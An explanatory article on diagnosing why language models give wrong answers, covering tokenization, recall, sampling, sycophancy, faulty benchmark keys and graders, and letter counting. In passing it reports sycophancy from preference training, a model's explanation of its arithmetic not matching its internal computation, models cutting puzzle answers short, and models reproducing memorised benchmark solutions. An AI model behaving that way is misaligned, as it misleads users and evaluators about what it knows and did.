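# Misdiagnosing why language models fail, and the wrong fixes that follow

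## How a language model produces an answer, and where errors arise

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude reply by continuing the user's question in this way. Most replies are right, but the wrong ones tend to read just as smoothly. People commonly call the wrong ones hallucinations, a word that describes how the output looks but not what went wrong in producing it.

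Different faults can produce the same wrong answer, and a fix for one may do nothing for another. Suppose a user asks a model for the birth year of Ilse Varnholt, an invented, little-known chemist born on 12 March 1887, and the model answers 1878. Tracing how the model processes the question can show where the error could have arisen.

### From the question to the answer

Before the model processes any text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, chunks that are often several characters long, and replaces each with a number. The model receives these numbers rather than the letters or digits themselves. The cuts may not fall where a reader would put them, so an error can start before the model has computed anything. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) ran the string 10271606, meaning 27 October 1606, through the tokenizers of several models. Those of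 Llama 3 and GPT-4o cut it into 102, 716 and 06, so no token matches the month, the day or the year. OLMo's tokenizer cut it into pairs of digits, and Llama 2's into single digits. If Varnholt's record gives her birth as 03121887, cutting it in threes yields 031, 218 and 87, which splits the year across two tokens.

Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer revises each token's list using the tokens before it, and in doing so may recombine the fragments of a split date. Bhatia and colleagues trained probes to tell whether two dates in a question were the same. Probes are small classifiers that try to read one piece of information from the numbers inside a model. In four models of the Qwen2.5 family, the probes succeeded at earlier layers in larger models. A model can therefore still process a date correctly when it has been split badly.

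Layers also combine facts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku found the capital of the state where Dallas is located. A representation of Texas became active first, and the model then combined it with a separate one linking Texas to Austin. A wrong intermediate result, such as a namesake of Varnholt's, would give a wrong answer with no visible trace of the mix-up.

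If the prompt includes no document about Varnholt, whatever a model writes about her comes from its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what its layers compute. Developers set them mainly in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The weights contain no entry for Varnholt that anyone could look up. Pretraining may not have encoded her birth year in a usable form, or it may have encoded the year in a way that a particular question does not retrieve.

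An experiment illustrates that second possibility. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models further on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Models given one biography per person answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly, although they had memorised the text. Models given five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled, answered over 96% correctly. Invented people suit such work because, as *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out, none of the facts follows from another, so a right answer must come from recall rather than inference. The same paper cites earlier work to argue that small models trained on such data store facts much as large ones do. Applying these results to a commercial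 assistant depends on that argument.

After the last layer, the model has a score for every possible next token. Software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random in proportion to them, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favors tokens with higher scores. Token $i$ with score $z_i$ gets the probability $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. Suppose that at $T = 1$ the model gives "188" a probability of 0.6 as the start of Varnholt's year and "187" a probability of 0.4. Two users in five will see a wrong decade. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of the wrong start falls to about 0.31, and it approaches zero as $T$ does. If the wrong start had been the more likely one, lowering the temperature would have made the error more frequent.

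Early tokens also limit what later ones can produce. Once a model has written "187", no further digit can turn it into 1887. The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists sampling and the tendency to build on an early mistake among the sources of false output.

When a model has no usable fact to draw on, sampling can lead it to invent a different answer each time it is asked. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

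Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the passage, so later steps can draw on any fact already written there. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, trained models until they gave everyone's birth month without error, yet the models still could not classify the month as even or odd unless they wrote it out first. But a chain of thought also adds places for errors, because any step may be false or may not follow from the one before.

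A model's explanation of its answer is not a reliable record of how it reached that answer. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one. When they traced the model's internal computation, they instead found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that determined its last digit. These paths do not match Claude's explanation, though the tracing method captures only part of the computation, even on short prompts, and may have missed something.

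Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, and developers train it further to make it a helpful assistant. In the most common form of preference training, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. People may prefer to be told they are right, which leads to sycophancy, where the model agrees with the user more than the user's evidence justifies. According to Zhang and colleagues, this later training can also teach the model to answer when it lacks the facts, because some examples call for facts it never learned. Training can also make the model abstain too often, so that it answers "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

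Finally, a developer can put the needed material into the prompt. Retrieval finds documents and adds them to the prompt, and tools such as calculators and search engines add their results as text. The search may fetch the wrong document or one that contains a mistake. Even when the document is relevant and correct, the model may depart from it. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs don't mention.

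### One wrong year, five causes

Any of these stages could have turned Varnholt's 1887 into 1878. The table lists five ways this could have happened and the fix each would need.

| Cause | How the model arrives at 1878 | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | The prompt includes a record with the date 03121887, and the tokenizer splits the year. | Write the date as 12 March 1887. |
| Missing fact | The training text hardly mentioned her birth, and the model produces a plausible year. | Supply a document that gives the date, or train the model to abstain. |
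| Failed recall | The model gives 12 March 1887 when asked for her full birth date, but 1878 when asked for the year alone. | Reword the question, or have the model write out the full date first. |
| Sycophancy | The user wrote, "I'm fairly sure it was 1878." | Leave the user's guess out of the prompt, or change the preference training. |
| Reasoning error | The model recalls that she died in December 1951 aged 64, and subtracts wrongly. | Have a calculator do the subtraction. |

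The failed recall in the table is less contrived than it looks. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may state a person's full birth date correctly and yet struggle to give the birth year alone. Asking that model for the full date would solve the problem without the expense of more training text about the person. If the model doesn't have the year at all, rewording the question only produces more guesses, as with Kalai's three birthdays. A calculator cannot help a model that is repeating what the user told it.

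### What "hallucination" has meant

The habit of calling all five "hallucination" has a history. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material", whether or not they were true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) likewise applied it to any part of a summary that the article did not support. One system in that study, summarising a news story about a London mayoral election, correctly placed the election in 2016. This counted as a hallucination because the story gave no year. But over 90% of the material that the systems added from outside the article was wrong.

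In 2022, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* still gave the standard definition of hallucination as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Chat assistants then came into wide use, and people asked them questions without supplying a source, so the answers had to be checked against facts about the world instead. Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier text or established facts, and they include statements that nobody can verify.

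In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how the term "hallucination" spread further, to the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They also show how its meanings conflict, using a prompt that includes a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would call this a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone using the word should state which body of facts counts as true and which source takes precedence when two disagree.

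Some writers would rather not use the word "hallucination" for a language model's errors. In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), Tshilidzi Marwala objects that a hallucination is a false perception and that a language model perceives nothing. Marwala suggests "model confabulation" or "data-driven fabrication" instead. In medicine, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) reports that some prefer this term because "fabrication" suggests malice, but acknowledges that "confabulation" is also borrowed from psychiatry.

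Both replacements also build a cause into the name, which is a problem for diagnosis. "Confabulation" fits an invented birthday well, but not a botched subtraction. It seems better to use "hallucination" for any false statement made with confidence, whatever produced it, and "confabulation" for a confident made-up answer that a model gives when it lacks the fact. Both definitions require confidence because an openly uncertain answer, such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1878", gives the reader a reason to check. This requirement follows *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), whose audit found that most papers on hallucination do not separate confident errors from openly uncertain answers.

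### What counts as evidence for a cause

Each row of the table could plausibly explain the error about Varnholt's year. To find out which explanation is right, an investigator has to change one suspected cause, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the error goes away. To test for sycophancy, for example, they would delete the user's guess and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Because sampling alone can change an answer, they would need to compare error rates over many runs with and without the guess, rather than one run of each.

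Researchers can make the most precise changes inside the model. In the Dallas example, Anthropic researchers kept the question the same but replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step and had not just memorised the final answer. Editing a prompt is less precise because a reworded question may also differ from the original in length, emphasis and how much it hints at the answer.

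An association can be misleading when no intervention has tested it. Bhatia and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to ten points on historical and future dates, which many tokenizers split more than recent ones. But such dates are presumably also rarer in training text, and that alone might explain the drop. Llama 2's tokenizer would help to separate the two explanations, because by their measure it splits dates from every period equally. If a model with that tokenizer also did worse on old dates, splitting could not be the reason.

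Their other results suggest that much of the trouble comes after the date has been read. GPT-4o-mini recognised the same date in two formats 96% of the time, yet got only 57% of the date arithmetic right. (Recognition was a yes-or-no question, so luck accounts for some of the gap.)

A cause may also matter in one setting and hardly at all in another. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how finely tokenizers split dates with how well models calculated with them. The correlation was −0.97 in Hausa, close to the strongest possible, but only −0.17 in English. The paper's tentative explanation is that models see the fragments often enough in English training text to piece them together. Someone who had studied only the Hausa errors would have good reason to rewrite dates, but doing so would probably help little in English.

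A successful repair may not reveal what caused an error, because one repair can act on several causes. If the prompt includes Varnholt's biography, the model will probably answer 1887, whether the year was missing from its weights or was there but the question failed to bring it out. It might also answer correctly if the user's guess had caused the error, because the biography could outweigh the guess. The correct answer shows that the biography is a workable fix for this question, but not whether the model needs new knowledge, which matters to anyone about to pay for more training.

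Some errors need two causes at once. The Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, active by default, that leads it to decline to answer. When a question concerns someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature that marks known names suppresses this circuit and the model answers. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, it stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

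The same failure can happen without tampering when a name is familiar to the model but it has no other information about the person. If Varnholt is such a case, the model gives the wrong year because it lacks the fact and also fails to decline to answer. Correcting either problem would stop it from answering 1878, but only supplying the fact would give the user the correct year, 1887.

An error can also have two causes, each enough to produce a wrong answer on its own. Suppose the year is missing and the user has also suggested 1878. If the suggestion is deleted, the model may write 1881. This test shows that the user's guess influenced the original answer, but removing the guess only replaces one wrong year with another.

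## Checking the question, the answer key and the test first

If someone typing the answer key for the question about Varnholt swapped two digits and entered 1878 instead of 1887, the grading program will count a model's correct answer as an error. Studying the model will not explain that error. Before looking for a cause, an investigator should therefore check that the answer really is wrong and that the model could have given the right one.

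Many collections of wrong answers come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions used to compare models. Faulty items are common in them. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, contain errors. Its own audit of Arabic benchmarks removed 5.3% of 69,168 items, ranging from 0.6% of one benchmark to 18.2% of another.

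These rates understate the problem for someone who starts from the answers marked wrong, because a faulty key marks correct answers as errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions and a model actually answers 90% correctly. The model will be marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 and on 95 of the other 950, so about a third of its apparent errors come from the key. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the share is more than four fifths.

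### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

Some answer keys are wrong because the program that computed them has a bug. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules to particular cases. In one of them, RuleArena Tax, a form tells the taxpayer to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that computed the key never replaced negative results with zero. In one case it carried forward −1,090 instead of 0, so the key showed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Fixing the bug changed 27 of the 300 answers. A developer who blamed the model's arithmetic for these mismatches might train it on the keyed answers and so teach it to ignore the form's instructions.

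Checking every key by hand is slow, so it helps to start with the questions most likely to have a wrong key. One warning sign is that several models choose the same answer and it differs from the key. In an audit of medical questions, *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 check 612 keys and a second reviewer try to defend each key that Claude flagged. The reviewer could not defend 125 of the flagged keys. Twelve models had taken the test, and on 94 of the questions that all twelve missed, at least eight had chosen the same answer. The reviewer rejected the key for 59 of those 94 questions.

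Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the models' ranking. The bad answer keys therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but anyone explaining the models' errors would need to account for them.

Statistical methods can also find suspect answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Of the questions the technique flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of the others.

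A flag is a reason to check a key against a source, but that check can be inconclusive. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, looked for bad keys among questions where a system had answered confidently and scored zero. It left about 95 keys unchanged because nobody could prove them wrong, even though a capable system disagreed with them. Looking only at failures also introduces a bias, because it misses wrong answers that the key accepts. Checking a random sample of the answers that passed would help correct for this.

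Other questions have no single right answer. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models to check the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic problems. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The faults included ambiguous wording, missing conditions and wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been faulty. Some of that gain may come from clearer questions being easier, so it does not measure how many correct answers the old key had rejected.

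Some ambiguous questions can be found without expert review. In PolicyGuardBench, a model judges whether a described series of actions breaks a policy. Xiao and Cai searched it for entries with identical text and found 60 groups in the test set where the answer key had "violation" for some entries and "no violation" for others. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text must fail at least 61 entries. Training it to prefer one reading would only change which entries it fails. The question needs more detail, or the key needs to accept every defensible answer.

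### Impossible tasks and output limits

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, started a public dispute over whether a set of failures came from the models or from the test. The researchers studied reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces without changing the rules, and a program checked every move.

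The dispute centered on two of the puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents, one per actor, cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

The models had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Beyond a certain size, their accuracy fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near the same point, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current reasoning models might face fundamental barriers.

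*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people can get at most five pairs across, while one that holds four or more can get any number across. The Apple team used a three-person boat even for puzzles with six or more pairs, and their program scored every attempt at these as a failure. Training could not raise a model's score on these puzzles, and penalising it for replying that no solution exists would teach it to invent one.

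The same fault occurs in more practical tests. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes medical calculations that a model cannot do with the information in the case it receives. It proposes changing the answer key for such cases to "N/A", so that the model would get credit for abstaining.

Lawsen's other main objection was about the length of the answers. To move $n$ disks, the solver moves the $n - 1$ smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore $M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1$, with $M(1) = 1$, which gives $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Lawsen estimated that writing a move takes about 10 tokens.

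| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list of moves | Fits in 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

No model could have written out a full solution for 13 or more disks. Even 12 would have been too many for a model that listed every move in its chain of thought, as the prompt asked, and again in its answer. A developer who read these failures as poor reasoning might pay for more reasoning training, when the model needed a higher output limit or a shorter form of answer. Truncation is easy to check for, because the reply breaks off partway and many services report when a model has hit its limit.

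However, the limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the whole list takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and argued that the models were cutting their answers short. One output read, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution. They usually succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result.

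Writing that program requires the model to know a famous algorithm, whereas listing the moves, as the original test required, means carrying the algorithm out for hundreds of steps without an error. The Apple team had already found that putting the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Both results fit a model that knows the procedure but cannot follow it reliably for long.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended the remaining puzzles by pointing to where the first mistake occurred. With ten disks, models typically made an illegal move within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves, and with eight disks they did so at around move 40 of 255. An answer that had only run out of room would have been correct until it stopped. The team also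 ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to check whether random sampling was causing the errors, and it still failed at eight disks.

Other researchers tested the length explanation directly. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that models given 30,000 tokens for the puzzle never ran out.

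The results for River Crossing were different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved some with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle with very few valid solutions. The models the Apple team tested had failed with just three pairs, in a puzzle that takes 11 moves. That puzzle is solvable, so the failure still counts, but Gemini's success shows that not all reasoning models of the time had this problem.

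The dispute ruled out the evidence from the largest puzzles, but a narrower finding remains. Several reasoning models from 2025 made illegal moves in Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even though the output limit left them ample room to finish. Those look like real reasoning errors. Raising the limit would not have prevented them, although a user who asked for a program would have got the solution.

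### Graders that reject correct answers

A model can also give the right answer and be marked wrong because of a fault in the scoring program. LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, includes 96 questions that ask how much tax someone owes. Xiao and Cai found that its scoring program deletes every full stop before reading the number, so it reads an answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713, about a hundred times the amount in the answer key. When they kept the decimal point and changed nothing else, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. Someone who had seen only the scores might have blamed the models' arithmetic and given them a calculator.

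The same scorer has a second fault. It accepts an answer $p$ when $|p/(r + 0.1) - 1| < 0.1$, where $r$ is the amount in the answer key. If the correct tax is zero, $p$ must lie between 0.09 and 0.11, but the scorer reads only whole numbers, so no answer could pass the four questions where no tax is owed.

Grading faults can far outnumber faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as scored by the evaluation suite HELM. About 30 were invalid. Grading problems accounted for 93.3% of these, and wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions for 3.3% each.

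Code is harder to grade than a numerical answer because many different programs can do the same job. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and edits the code, and hidden tests then check whether the repair works. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each problem. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

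In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems were extremely difficult or impossible to pass because of serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only repairs written in one particular way. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working repair failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In one of these cases, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

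OpenAI had picked these 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated (recorded in its *SWE-bench Verified*). A model scoring 80.9% fails about 95 problems, so bad tests could account for many of the best models' remaining failures, although the problems with bad tests may not be the ones those models failed.

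A model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the solution. This was OpenAI's second reason for abandoning the benchmark. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not call for, and the model's chain of thought included the version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. More training on public code might therefore raise a model's score without making it better at repairing software.

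OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Expert screening had not been enough for SWE-bench Verified either. Yet in March 2026 the evaluation group METR still called it "a fairly reasonable assumption" that Verified's tests rejected no repair that a project's maintainers would accept, partly because people had checked the tests. OpenAI's audit of Verified makes that assumption hard to defend.

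Even a fair test can fail because of the computer it runs on. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its systems, for instance because a test needs network access. In February 2026 it upgraded the models' tools, the test environments and the token limits at the same time, and scores improved significantly.

Loosening a strict grader can make it accept wrong answers. In a task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, a model must tell managers what some equipment costs and whether their budgets cover it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the right totals but said the opposite of the truth about whether the budgets were sufficient, and the grader gave them full marks. Anyone who repairs a grader should test it on answers known to be wrong as well as on correct ones.

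### Information missing from the prompt

The last check is whether the prompt contained the information the model needed. Contracts often define a familiar word in one clause and use it in another. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model given only the second clause cannot tell that the duty does not cover similar names that are not on the list.

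Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied this problem with multiple-choice questions from four sources: a vocabulary they invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group, real commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. Models answered each question with and without the definition.

On the invented vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70% of 761 questions correctly without the definition and 97% with it. Adding the definition corrected 209 of the model's 229 errors and made only 6 correct answers wrong. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of each term and used that, it corrected 86 errors but made 79 correct answers wrong. Asking a model to think harder about a word does not help much if the prompt leaves out the definition.

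In real contracts, adding the definitions fixed only about half of the errors. GPT-5.6-terra got 320 of 1,500 questions wrong without them. Adding them corrected 163 of these but turned 83 correct answers into errors, so accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 84.0%. Some definitions point to other parts of the contract, and one question depended on a blacked-out exhibit. Models had also drafted the questions and answer keys, and some were faulty. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions from all four sources, most chosen because two checking models had disagreed, and judged 14 to be invalid or unsupported by the source. The study's results cannot show how many of the remaining errors came from each of these problems.

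The result also depends on how the questions were written. On a separate set of 671 contract questions built around the definitions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. Accuracy also rose from about 66% to 93% for Reddit and from 67% to 94% for the exchange. But the models that wrote those questions had seen the definitions, and many of the answer keys were doubtful. Two checking models both supported the key for only 3 of 20 Reddit questions and 5 of 20 exchange questions.

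Errors of this kind can be very stable, so they are easy to mistake for something the model has learned wrongly. The made-up birthdays for Adam Kalai changed every time, but on the invented vocabulary DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated 93 of its 229 wrong answers in all ten further attempts. Taking the most common of the ten answers still left 142 questions wrong. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed. When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong, or the models may all lack the same definition.

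More training would be a poor fix, since the next contract may define the same word differently. Ordinary retrieval often misses the definition too. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. A better fix is to store each definition with links to the clauses that use it, and to supply them together. To check whether a wrong answer needs this fix, an investigator can show the exact prompt to someone who knows the subject but has not seen the rest of the document. If that person cannot work out the answer either, the prompt is missing necessary information.

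## Letter counting and the tokenizer

The question "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" has only one correct answer and needs no extra information, so a wrong reply must be the model's error. In 2024 even leading models answered "two". The most popular explanation was the tokenizer. GPT-4o, for example, receives "strawberry" as the three tokens "st", "raw" and "berry", so none of the r's is a separate token.

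If that diagnosis is right, giving a model the letters one at a time should fix the problem. Several groups tested this and related predictions in 2024 and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they designed their tests differently.

Tokenization hides a word's letters from a model but doesn't make counting them impossible. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens, here 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Because a vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store a count for every letter in every token and add up the counts. A correct answer requires both identifying the letters in each token and keeping a tally, and a wrong answer could come from a failure at either step.

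### The 2024 studies

In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) drew 500 words at random from an English word list and asked nine models how often a given letter occurred in each. GPT-4o answered 82.4% of the questions correctly, and eight smaller open models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. Xu and Ma then tried separating the letters, first by putting dashes, spaces or commas between them, and then by overriding the tokenizer so that a model received the word as single-letter tokens. Neither change noticeably improved accuracy, and some models did worse. They reasoned that separating the letters should have helped if tokenization were the cause, so they rejected that diagnosis.

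The study's result is hard to dismiss because most of its questions required hardly any counting. The letter in question occurred 1.22 times per word on average and never less than once, so the right answer must have been "one" at least 78% of the time. A program that always replied "one" would have beaten all eight open models. Llama 3 got about 65% of the questions wrong, so most of its errors must have involved a letter that occurs only once. For example, it counted two a's in "confusable", which has one. Separating the letters still did not help. But because so few questions involved repeated letters, the study provides little evidence about words like "strawberry", where the model has to add up several r's.

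Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, tested eight models on 10,000 words. They asked for the count of every letter in a word, in a fixed data format with no other text, and treated the word as an error if any count was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half. The models seldom listed letters not in the word. They had far more trouble with letters that occurred more than once, and usually undercounted them.

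Across the eight models, errors correlated at 0.45 to 0.72 with repetition in a word, measured as its number of letters minus its number of distinct letters. The correlation with the number of tokens was only 0.14 to 0.30. The word's frequency made almost no difference. One possible reason for the low counts is that most letters occur once or not at all in a word, so "one" is usually a good guess. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) later found that small Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly gave one fixed answer, typically "1", although a model may compute the right count internally and then suppress it.

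Fu and colleagues also compared letters that occur twice in the same token with letters that occur once in each of two tokens. The error rates were similar, and they concluded that tokenization was not the main problem. But in both cases the model has to count letters hidden inside tokens, so the comparison suggests only that it matters little where the tokenizer cuts a word. Because all the words reached the models as ordinary tokens, neither this comparison nor the weak correlation with the number of tokens can show whether the models would have done better with words split into single letters.

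Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, found the opposite. They generated random strings of a's and b's, 1,000 in each of three length ranges, and asked GPT-4o mini to count one of the letters. They couldn't change the model's tokenizer, so they changed how they wrote the strings. The tokenizer splits a plain run of letters into tokens of about two to four letters each, but when each letter is in quotation marks and separated by commas, it becomes its own token.

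They ran every format with and without a chain of thought. Their prompt told the model to write down a running count as it went through the string, which kept a poor choice of reasoning steps from confounding the comparison.

### Two causes at once

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for counting a's in strings of 30 to 40 letters.

| | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 6.4% | 2.0% |
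| Separated letters | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Separating the letters and adding a chain of thought together raise accuracy by almost 50 points, but testing either change alone would hide this. Separating the letters alone raises accuracy from 6.4% to 7.9%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 1,000 strings, so a researcher who tried only that might wrongly conclude that tokens do not matter. Adding only a chain of thought lowers accuracy to 2.0%, which might lead a researcher to conclude, also wrongly, that the model's trouble has nothing to do with a lack of written steps. Separating the letters adds 1.5 points without a chain of thought and 54.1 points with one.

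This happens because either problem alone is enough to make the count wrong. Without a chain of thought, the model has to count 30 or more letters within a fixed number of layers, and separating the letters does not add layers. With a chain of thought and ordinary tokens, it can write down a running count, but it may add the wrong amount at each step because it cannot reliably determine how many a's are in a token such as "abaa". The errors fit this explanation. On plain strings, every wrong count was too low, sometimes by a lot. When each letter was its own token, most wrong counts were within three of the right answer.

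A change that brings no improvement shows only that it was not enough under those conditions. If two causes are plausible, the safe course is to test all four combinations: neither fix, each fix alone, and both together.

It also helps to try easier questions. On strings of 10 to 20 letters, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 30.1% with ordinary tokens and no chain of thought. Adding a chain of thought alone raised it to 45.7%, separating the letters alone raised it to 50.7%, and doing both raised it to 96.8%. Either researcher would have detected a real cause on these shorter strings. On the long ones, fixing one fault made no visible difference because the other was so severe.

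This makes the 2024 studies easier to reconcile. Xu and Ma separated the letters without asking for a chain of thought, so their test compares the two cells in the left-hand column. Fu and colleagues used ordinary tokens and forbade any text besides the counts, so their whole study falls in the top left cell. Neither study tested separated letters with a model that also writes out its steps.

When Xu and Ma asked GPT-4o for a chain of thought, with ordinary words and ordinary tokens, it scored close to 100%, even though that combination gave the worst score in the table. GPT-4o probably did well because a chain of thought about a real word often begins by spelling it. Llama 3 first counted two a's in "confusable", but when asked to reason, it wrote out "c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e" and correctly counted one. Spelling a word writes each letter as a separate item, so the chain of thought provides both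 the separated letters and the tally.

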